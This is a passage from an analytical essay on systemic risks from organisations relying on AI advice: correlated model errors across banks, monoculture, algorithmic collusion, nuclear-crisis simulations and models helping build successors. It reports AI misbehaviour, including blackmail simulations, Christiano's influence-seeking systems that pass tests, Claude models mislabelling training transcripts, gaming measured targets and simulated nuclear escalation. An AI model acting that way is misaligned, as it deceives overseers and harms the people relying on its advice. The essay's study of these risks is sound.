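A cap on the order form protects one hospital from one agent's mistakes, but it doesn't address a fault shared by hundreds of hospitals that bought the same assistant. OpenAI gave a similar example in which several banks consult GPT-4 about the same economic risks. The banks may unintentionally make similar decisions and create a new systemic risk, meaning a risk to the financial system as a whole.

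A bank that fails to foresee a fall in office rents loses money on its own loans, and healthier banks take over its customers. If most banks fail to foresee it, they lend too much to the same landlords and cut their lending together when rents fall, and few healthy banks are left to step in. This can happen even if none of the banks in the example is careless.

### Ten banks and one missed risk

Suppose each of ten banks has a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular risk, and the trouble spreads if five or more miss it. If the banks err independently, the chance of that is

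Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k), summed from k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016,

or about one risk in 600. If all ten follow a single model that also misses 10 per cent of risks, they miss it together, and the chance is 10 per cent.

Some independent judgement hardly changes this. Suppose each bank follows the model with probability 0.8 and otherwise judges alone, missing the risk with probability 0.1. When the model misses the risk, each bank misses it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so five or more almost certainly do. When the model spots the risk, each bank misses it with probability 0.02, and five or more practically never do. The overall chance that five or more banks miss the risk is still about 10 per cent. If each bank follows the model only 30 per cent of the time, that chance is about 3 per cent, eighteen times what it would be if every bank judged alone.

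In all of these cases, one bank in ten misses the risk on average, so a supervisor who counted mistakes would see no deterioration. The shared model would often look like an improvement, because all ten banks would spot a risk 90 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for ten independent banks. A more accurate model helps, but it would have to miss only one risk in 600 for the system to be as safe as it is with ten independent banks that each miss one in ten.

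### Why asking more advisers stops helping

A cautious bank might ask several models and average their answers. Suppose n advisers forecast its loan losses. Each adviser's error has variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs² each, divided by n², which simplifies to

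s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as the bank adds advisers, but the first doesn't. If each forecast is typically off by 3 percentage points, the average of ten independent forecasts is typically off by about 0.95. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten is off by 2.4 points and the average of a hundred by 2.3. Ten correlated advisers are therefore as accurate as 1/(0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7.

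A correlation of 0.6 is close to what researchers have found for small language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that few people know. Errors in answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such answers were worth only 1.65 independent ones. The correlation was 0.91 for two answers from the same model, so asking a different model helps, but not very much.

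### Whether several vendors solve the problem

Banks can choose among models from competing developers, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random errors.

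When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, even if different companies had built them. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by only about 2 points. A model sold by Google and one sold by the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both erred, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. A bank that bought both to get a second opinion would have gained little from the second model.

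Later studies point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, less often than the best single model, at 90.5 per cent.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. They came from eight families but were worth only about 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.
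- In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

The Colombian result is striking because voting works well when errors are independent. If fifteen independent voters were each right three-quarters of the time, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

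However, these tests don't establish that the models share a flaw. The Fermi study warns that questions with unusual properties, or mistakes in the answer key, would also make errors correlate. If the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly are marked as making the same error. This could also explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy, since mistakes in the key may account for a larger share of a better model's recorded errors.

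Forecasts are closer to what OpenAI's banks wanted. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, such as whether something would happen by a given date. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise", but the figure exaggerates their similarity. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two models that are asked about the same event therefore have the same outcome in both errors. If two programs chose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of

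0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86,

although the programs had nothing in common. Better evidence of a shared lean is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

To see what competition among vendors could do for the ten banks, suppose each follows a different model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents shared errors with a common factor. In a simple version, each model has a hidden score

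Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ,

where U is the same for all models, ξ is separate for each, and both follow the standard bell curve. A model misses the risk if its score falls below a threshold, set here so that each misses 10 per cent of risks.

| How the ten banks judge | Chance that five or more miss the risk |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.16% |
| With a weak common factor (ρ = 0.2) | about 2% |
| Each follows a different model (ρ = 0.6) | about 7% |
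| All follow the same model | 10% |

If ρ is about 0.6, using ten vendors instead of one removes less than a third of the danger. But 0.6 is an assumption. The studies above measured other kinds of correlation on other tasks, and nobody appears to have measured ρ for the economic risks a bank would ask about.

### Varied answers can still share a lean

Other research seems to contradict the idea that models all give the same advice. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran, Fogliato and Wu had agents based on four language models carry out nearly 5,000 complete data analyses. For each of three datasets, the agents tested one hypothesis, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses as invalid. The rest still reached different conclusions, often about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On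 a question about television news and political views, some valid analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex.

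This is good evidence that two organisations with the same agent may get different analyses, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. Suppose 100 hospitals each ask the same assistant to choose between two equally good suppliers, B and D, and it picks B 70 times. Two hospitals chosen at random would get different answers about 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the assistant had no bias. Comparing hospitals in pairs would show plenty of variety, but B would win 70 contracts instead of about 50.

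Alizadeh and colleagues found that two agents' estimates were close to the human ones on most of the survey questions they looked at. But when the agents combined the questions into one overall scale, both differed from the human teams in the same direction. The researchers suspect that both agents tend to build the scale from a more uniform set of questions than people do. One scale in one study is only slight evidence of a shared habit, but comparing individual runs would miss a habit of this kind.

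The variety also depends on the instructions. Bertran and colleagues used prompts ranging from a sceptical one to one that openly encouraged the agent to search for a supportive result. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. In the immigration study, an instruction to look for supportive findings raised the share of runs in which Claude Code endorsed the hypothesis from 10 to 90 per cent, while its numerical estimates hardly changed. If a vendor puts such an instruction in a product it sells to a thousand companies, their results will lean the same way however many methods the agents try.

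Organisations that use the same model may still get independent advice if their data and prompts differ. The hospitals' data is largely different, since each has its own repair records and complaints, but banks that ask about the economy use mostly the same published figures. Different prompts may also produce less independence than they seem to. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that the researcher held anti-immigration views, the agents changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Two banks could therefore write quite different prompts, receive very different reports and still reach the same forecast.

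### What a shared adviser costs

Economists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and no unexpected shock occurs.

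In a simplified hiring example, two firms hire one person each, in turn, from a long list with one outstanding candidate. An algorithm spots her 80 per cent of the time, and each firm's own recruiter 70 per cent. If both firms use the algorithm, the second overlooks her whenever the first does, so the chance that either hires her is 80 per cent. If both use their recruiters, and the recruiters err independently, the chance is 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent. If one firm uses the algorithm and the other its recruiter, the chance is highest, at 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94 per cent.

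The second firm has a reason to choose that arrangement. If the first firm used the algorithm and the candidate is still available, the algorithm has already passed her over. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms choose rationally whether to adopt a common technology, having that option can reduce welfare only modestly. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

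These results are reassuring about hiring, but they apply only partly to banks. A firm can react sensibly to monoculture only if it knows which model its competitors use, and banks don't usually publish that. The damage also adds up differently, because ten banks that fail in the same month can do far more than ten times the damage of one failure, while ten firms that each overlook a good candidate lose roughly ten times as much as one firm does.

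*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also argues that a shared adviser could outperform separate advisers if it combined many algorithms. In its simulations, a shared combination did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single shared algorithm did worst. But the combined algorithms need to make independent errors, and the Colombian vote shows what can happen when they don't.

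Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas almost everybody got one when the firms ranked applicants at random. This comparison makes the models look worse than it should, because the firms all used the same job description. Twenty perfect recruiters would have agreed on the best quarter and turned away the other 75 per cent everywhere. To show harm, a study would have to count the applicants whom every firm turned away by mistake.

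### Prices that rise without an agreement

In algorithmic collusion, which the system card also mentioned, pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without their owners agreeing to it. Suppose two suppliers sell identical tubing that costs them £6 a box, and the hospitals buy 100 boxes a week from whichever is cheaper, or 50 from each if the prices are equal. At £10, each supplier earns 50 × £4 = £200 a week. A supplier that cuts its price to £9 gets every order and earns £300 that week. If the other also charges £9 from the following week, each earns £150 a week. The supplier that cut its price gained £100 in the first week but loses £50 in each later week, so its gain is gone after two weeks of equal prices.

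Two programs that adjust prices by trial and error could both learn that price cuts are unprofitable and stay at £10, so the hospitals would pay £1 more for every box. The programs would have done this without sending each other messages, and the managers might not know about it.

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England applied the same concern to trading, warning that models which learn in markets with other models might facilitate collusion or other manipulation without their managers intending or noticing it. The models might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Bank described these as future possibilities if such models come to trade with more autonomy, and did not report a case of either.

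Suppliers who all ask the same language model for a price might charge similar prices even if no program has learned to respond to a competitor. Claude recommended $64 on average in the T-shirt experiment, so prices might cluster around that figure if every shirt maker asked it. A maker who noticed could profit by charging $60, so this clustering should be easier to break than collusion, in which a competitor's program punishes price cuts.

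### What financial authorities say

The Bank of England's 2025 document gives an example similar to OpenAI's. If many firms use the same open-source components or data, an unknown error in them could cause all the firms to misjudge certain risks and misprice loans. The Bank compared this with the 2008 financial crisis, which it attributed partly to a collective mispricing of risk. It also warned that traders with similar models could take similar positions and then all have to sell at once, driving prices down further.

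The comparison with 2008 also supports the doubt that language models add much to the danger. Banks made that mistake together without language models, since they already read the same reports and copied each other's strategies. Ten banks with a shared model should therefore be compared with ten banks whose staff already think somewhat alike. If their common factor is 0.2, an invented but moderate value, the chance of a joint failure is already about 2 per cent, and a shared model makes it five times as high rather than sixty times.

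Spiro's results suggest that models may have learned some of this herding from people. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters erred on similar subjects to the models, though the comparison covered only five broad subjects. Spiro also tested whether models had influenced people, using 179 forecasts that people had made on the website Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found no influence that the events themselves couldn't explain. But the later forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when many forecasters may not yet have used a chatbot for this, and the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow the models.

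The Bank also thought that better use of data could prevent some of the forced selling, and that more personalised investment advice could make investors' positions less alike. In April 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told a parliamentary committee in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms had apparently not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk. She added that the risks would probably grow, possibly quickly, and that the Bank was working on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd.

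This reassurance rests on limited data. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses. Few of those authorities collected data on whether AI was causing firms to act alike, but many more asked which outside suppliers firms used. That is a reasonable start, though the studies of shared errors suggest that having different suppliers is weak evidence that firms receive different advice.

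The authorities also worry more about other AI risks than about correlated advice. In a letter to the G20 countries published in August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), stressed the effect of advanced models on cyber risk (FSB, 2026). According to Orrick (2026), a law firm, the 12 practices that the FSB proposed for financial institutions in June include managing concentration in the AI supply chain. The FSB has since finalised the practices, which cover how each institution manages its own AI. A bank that followed all 12 could therefore still share a blind spot with its competitors.

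The Bank of England returned to the subject in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the warning by the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that many AI agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings and cash shortages. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank also cited recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services when it warned firms against relying on a single provider of critical software.

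Having a second provider protects a bank much better against an outage than against an error that both providers' models make. Everybody notices an outage within minutes, and the bank can switch to the other provider. An underestimated risk is harder to notice because the model still produces fluent reports, and the second model may well underestimate the same risk.

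## Whether leverage inside organisations could lead to catastrophe

Catastrophe here means either very many deaths or damage to society that nobody can repair. That is worse than past banking crises, which did great damage but from which economies recovered. The five premises establish at most that models can make outcomes worse through organisations whose staff behave normally. A hospital group overpaying for tubing would fit that description, so the premises alone don't show that models could cause a catastrophe.

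Leverage inside an organisation can lead to catastrophe only if at least one further condition holds: the decision can't be undone, the organisation controls means of killing on a large scale, such as missiles or dangerous viruses, or people hand over their judgement so gradually that they can't take it back when they want to. The first two often occur together, as in a missile launch, while the third can happen without any single bad decision.

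Very small leans matter when so much depends on each choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear power goes through 20 serious crises in a generation and its staff consult a model in half of them. The output raises the chance of a disastrous choice by one percentage point, and review stops half of the changed decisions. The leverage formula gives

20 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05,

or about a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The hospital could ignore a lean of one point. Review also has to work in advance, because nobody can recall a missile that has landed.

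### An AI that only answers questions

Researchers argued about the advice channel long before companies sold assistants. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. The idea appealed to people who feared that a system far more intelligent than humans might pursue flawed goals, because without tools it could do harm only through somebody who acted on its answers. The three philosophers concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but still potentially dangerous.

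Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle how to end an epidemic and receives a vaccine design hundreds of pages long. If the ministry's scientists can check the design, they can reject a bad one, but otherwise they have to trust it or do without. If they trust it, the ministry's factories will make the vaccine, even though the oracle can't act on its own. Safety then depends less on the oracle's lack of tools than on whether people can check its answer. Asking for a mathematical proof is fairly safe, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one.

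LessWrong's *Oracle AI* lists other precautions that the paper discusses, including physical isolation and "utility indifference", which means designing a system to have no stake in whether some event happens. The paper also considers social engineering, in which the oracle talks its keepers into something.

Organisations have since done almost the opposite. Thousands of untrained people read their models' output, many of the models have tools, and nobody limits the questions to those with checkable answers. However, these models are much weaker than the imagined oracle, which makes a single catastrophic deception less likely. The oracle debate supports the conclusion that removing the tools doesn't remove the danger, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is with models that are only somewhat better than people at some tasks.

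### Losing control without a takeover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two routes to an AI catastrophe. Both are slower than the one he doubted, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

In one, machine learning makes organisations much better at getting what they can measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a system trained to reduce reports might discourage victims from coming forward. At the hospital, an assistant whose developer rewards it for satisfied buyers could learn to write reassuring memos. Organisations pursued bad measures long before computers, so this argument holds only if models make the habit worse. They could, because a system that pursues a measure harder will find more ways to improve it without advancing the real goal.

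Christiano's other route begins with training, which selects for behaviour that scores well. A system that sought influence would also have a reason to score well, because good results would get it used more widely. Performance tests couldn't distinguish it from a system that was good at its job. If many institutions came to depend on such systems, a shock such as a war could cause the systems to fail together, when people were least able to manage without them.

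This route requires systems with lasting aims of their own. In the blackmail simulations, models acted on something like such aims in contrived settings, but neither those simulations nor any later evidence shows a model keeping such an aim for months while doing ordinary work. The argument about measures does not depend on hidden aims, so it is the more credible of the two for the models that organisations use now.

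In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a case that doesn't depend on hidden aims. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they have to treat people tolerably well. The hospital group listens to a ward sister's complaint about the pumps partly because it can't run the ward without her.

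If software replaces that work, the second kind of influence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to become less responsive to them. The comparison is fair, but Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Institutions that already work well before the change may hold up better than the argument suggests.

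In their account, politicians might still formally make the decisions, but ask AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Officials who try to keep people involved would lose out to rivals who work faster by leaving people out. This could happen without any AI system planning to seize power.

Losing the ability to work without a model becomes hard to reverse once the people who could do the work are gone. Suppose a ministry has 100 officials who can draft a law without a model, and each year a tenth of those remaining leave and are not replaced. After seven years, fewer than half are left. The ministry could still recover, with difficulty, by training new ones, unless the people who could teach them have left too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the danger as many smaller disruptions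 that weaken a society's resilience until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. For the ministry, that event might be a long failure of the model during a national emergency.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually lose all ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to meet their basic needs. That conclusion depends on AI replacing most human labour, which is a much bigger claim than saying that people defer to a model's advice. The central banks' survey shows little sign of this so far, since most executives reported no effect on employment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled when models were only as capable as a good assistant, institutions would still need people.

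The early steps are easier to observe than the end point. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation and AI's role in forming policy. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing revenue from AI, though they expect such limits to delay the problem more than solve it, because anyone who ignores them gains an advantage. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

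### Nuclear crises in simulation

In a nuclear crisis, a single irreversible decision could kill vast numbers of people. Several studies have put language models into simulated crises, but most gave the model the leader's job, which is not the arrangement governments say they intend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

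In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions from trade talks to nuclear attack. No human could intervene. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues thought that real models were more likely to advise people than act on their own, and that this would be safer, but they warned that officials might come to carry out the models' proposals with minimal deliberation.

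Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users can control much of this escalation. They reran part of the game with a small model that had little safety training. When they lowered its temperature, the setting for how randomly it chooses each word, almost to zero, the average escalation score fell by 48 per cent. A short instruction to first think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

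Those are large effects for little effort, but they come from one model and ten runs per condition. The score also didn't measure whether a nation achieved its objectives, so surrendering everything would have looked like success. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, a different 50 words could presumably increase it. Lowering the temperature removes rare, extreme answers but leaves any consistent tendency in place.

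In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a more elaborate game. Each turn, both sides said what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had said. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games.

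| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic attack, or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games, and the last column overstates GPT-5.2's willingness to choose all-out war. In both games where it reached all-out war, it had chosen a lesser action, which a rule that simulates accidents raised to the maximum. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

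Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder for models to choose, or that models may regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that could see the results of earlier turns therefore had a strong incentive to escalate. Real leaders have other things to lose, including their cities.

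The effect of deadlines is more troubling. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, an official who had seen the model play only without a deadline would have had a poor idea of what it might do under one.

Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". A business experiment suggests that a model that chooses to fight as a leader might not recommend fighting as an adviser. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini would keep putting money into a failing investment. In 500 attempts as an adviser, the model never endorsed an executive's plan to put more money into a division that was doing badly. When the prompt made it an executive whose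 career, share options and family finances were tied to a failing division, it gave that division 69 per cent of the budget on average. Payne's prompts likewise gave each leader a personality and a reputation to defend, so the same models may be less aggressive as advisers than they were in his games.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a state in 76 escalation scenarios, each with several variations. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM, though nearly all of GLM's recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

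There is no correct rate to compare these rates with, and the researchers didn't put the same questions to human advisers. The models also had to pick from a fixed list and couldn't ask for more information. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so they may have been predicting what North Korea would do instead of advising it well.

When Jensen and colleagues asked language models each question five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. If a model were advising on a thousand purchases of tubing, errors like that would largely cancel out. A crisis may involve only one decision, and the advice could depend on which run a staff officer happened to use. Adding sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike to the prompts also made three of the models choose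 nuclear options more often, and a frightened official might well write such sentences.

Commanders, ministers and a leader can still reject a bad recommendation before it leads to war, but they need time to do so. The surviving recordings of Kennedy's meetings with his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis run to 43 hours, whereas a warning of incoming missiles may leave minutes. In those minutes, a model that summarises the warning data could matter more than one that recommends a response, because nobody would have time to reread the data. The simulations did not test that task, and although they can reveal bad behaviour, they can't rule it out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

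### Models that help to build the next models

AI laboratories differ from other organisations because their product may become dangerous and because they use their current models to build the next ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

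The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent. Writing code is also different from deciding what to build, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Even if the companies' figures are much too high, models clearly make many of the small choices in this work.

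Some of those choices affect what the next model learns. A researcher may ask a model to sort training examples, grade answers or judge whether a safety method has worked. In an experiment uncomfortably close to this, Claude models mislabelled transcripts that developers would supposedly use to train their successors. In the Greenfields trial, experts mostly adopted their agent's choice of method. A safety researcher who did the same could report in good faith that a new model was safer than it was.

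Whether such a lean grows depends on how much of it each model passes on. Suppose each model's work adds 2 percentage points of lean to its successor, which also inherits half of the existing lean. The total never exceeds 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 points. If the successor instead inherits 110 per cent of the existing lean, because a leaning model selects data that strengthen the lean, the total reaches about 32 points after ten generations and keeps rising.

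Neither figure is based on measurement. Laboratories retrain, test and discard a great deal, which should weaken what a model passes on. They can also ask another developer's model to relabel a sample. This easy check would probably have exposed the false labels, since the other developers' models made far fewer of them. But researchers have to suspect a particular bias before they know which sample to check. And a bias in the laboratory becomes catastrophic only if the resulting model can do great harm and also passes everyone else's tests.

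### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest version of the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factory owners needed decades to benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. They think organisations will also take a long time to trust AI with anything important, especially where mistakes can kill people.

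If adoption is slow, organisations may not be consulting models on decisions that matter. Survey evidence partly supports this objection, as most executives use AI for an hour a week or less. But asking a chatbot for advice doesn't require building a new system, and British executives' use has risen fast. Adoption is more likely to be slow for agents that run a hospital's equipment than for a memo that somebody pastes into an e-mail. Elbaum and Panter, who are not alarmists, write that the American government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action.

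Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody would give a system consequential decisions until it had proved reliable on lesser ones. Sensible organisations promote people this way, and the method should catch many bad systems. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline shows how it can fail, because routine work may never produce the conditions that change a system's behaviour. A long record of good results may also make people check less, as OpenAI predicted in 2023.

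They expect that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which bears on the premise that people adopt what a model recommends. The Bayreuth experiment counts against this prediction, since the chatbot steered more people into the worse fund than human advisers on commission did. But the sums were small, and a general deciding whether to fire has far more reason to resist persuasion than someone choosing an index fund.

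Sceptics argue that organisations can't always turn decisions into action, because rival institutions can stop them. A ministry's bad plan may have to get past a parliament, a court, the press and officials who refuse to carry it out. Even one outsider can stop a harmful act, as the maintainer who rejected malicious code did. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can also corrupt each other, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. They add that relying on one institution to restrain another can move the problem. If the state supports everyone put out of work by AI, people depend on the state more and have less power over it. Their examples show that rival institutions can fail, but the tobacco companies eventually lost much of that fight.

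Law and liability support the premise's opponents on the question of review, because a company that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to look for them. Cruise, which lost its permits to run driverless taxis in California after an accident, later closed its taxi business, while its more careful competitor Waymo survived. Liability should work well for infusion pumps, but less well for a loss larger than everything the company owns, because no court can collect the difference. It hardly applies to a government at war, or to a gradual loss of influence for which nobody in particular is responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument is strongest for commercial organisations and doesn't settle the nuclear case.

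The sceptics' simplest argument is that a model's advice has never caused a catastrophe. There is no public record of one, but a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence if such events are rare. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, three years would pass without one 97 per cent of the time. A stronger argument is that smaller disasters, such as a bankruptcy or a botched evacuation resulting from a bad summary, should come first, and that many should have happened by now.

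Language models may already have contributed to serious failures without anyone reporting it. Investigators would find the signed decision and the people who signed it, but they would learn about the model only if somebody had kept its output and thought to mention it. Few of the Greenfields analysts mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. An absence of reported cases is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent, spectacular failures, but poor evidence about ordinary failures that could become serious in the wrong organisation. Inquiries into accidents and failed policies could start to fill this gap in the evidence by asking for the prompts and summaries that the decision-makers used.

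## Human oversight: when review catches bad advice and when it does not

Review inside an organisation sometimes catches harmful advice before anybody acts on it, so the argument's fifth premise, that it doesn't, is false as a universal claim. The maintainer who refused the malicious code caught it in time, and so does any buyer who opens a bid and finds that the summary has the wrong payment term. The argument therefore depends on how often reviewers are in a position to do the same.

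### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the model, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to refuse and a reason to use that authority. If any one of these is missing, the review may achieve little.

A reviewer with a well-written memo feels informed and can easily overlook independent information. The hospital's committee can check the memo for contradictions, but it can find a mistake in B's payment term only by checking the bids, and it can learn about the complaints only from the ward. A longer report doesn't necessarily help. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) presents a tool that charts the choices AI agents made across a collection of analyses, and its case study found measurable gaps between the agents' code and their written accounts. A reviewer who read only the accounts could miss a choice that affected the result.

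Reading the six hundred pages of bids at two minutes a page takes 20 hours, so a buyer with 15 minutes for each memo will read only the memo. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green, a professor there, on people who oversee software such as Gmail's spam protection. He says they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, and may not be good at judging which accounts to ban.

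A reviewer's authority and motive are harder to see from outside. A junior buyer may have the right to reject the assistant's ranking, but then has to explain the delay to a director who trusts the software. This is probably common, since Charter's survey found that executives trust AI more than their staff do. Rejecting the ranking is also riskier for the buyer than following it. If B's pumps turn out badly, the buyer can point to the ranking, but a buyer who chose D instead would take the blame alone if D's pumps failed. A small bonus for accuracy may not change this much, since in the experiments on AI advice, rewards for correct answers barely restored people's willingness to say "I don't know".

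### When a reviewer makes the result worse

People who do a task worse than the software also tend to supervise it badly. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the research was done, combinations often fell short in decision-making but showed promise in creative work. They also did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI.

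*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. The results were worse when people made the final decision.

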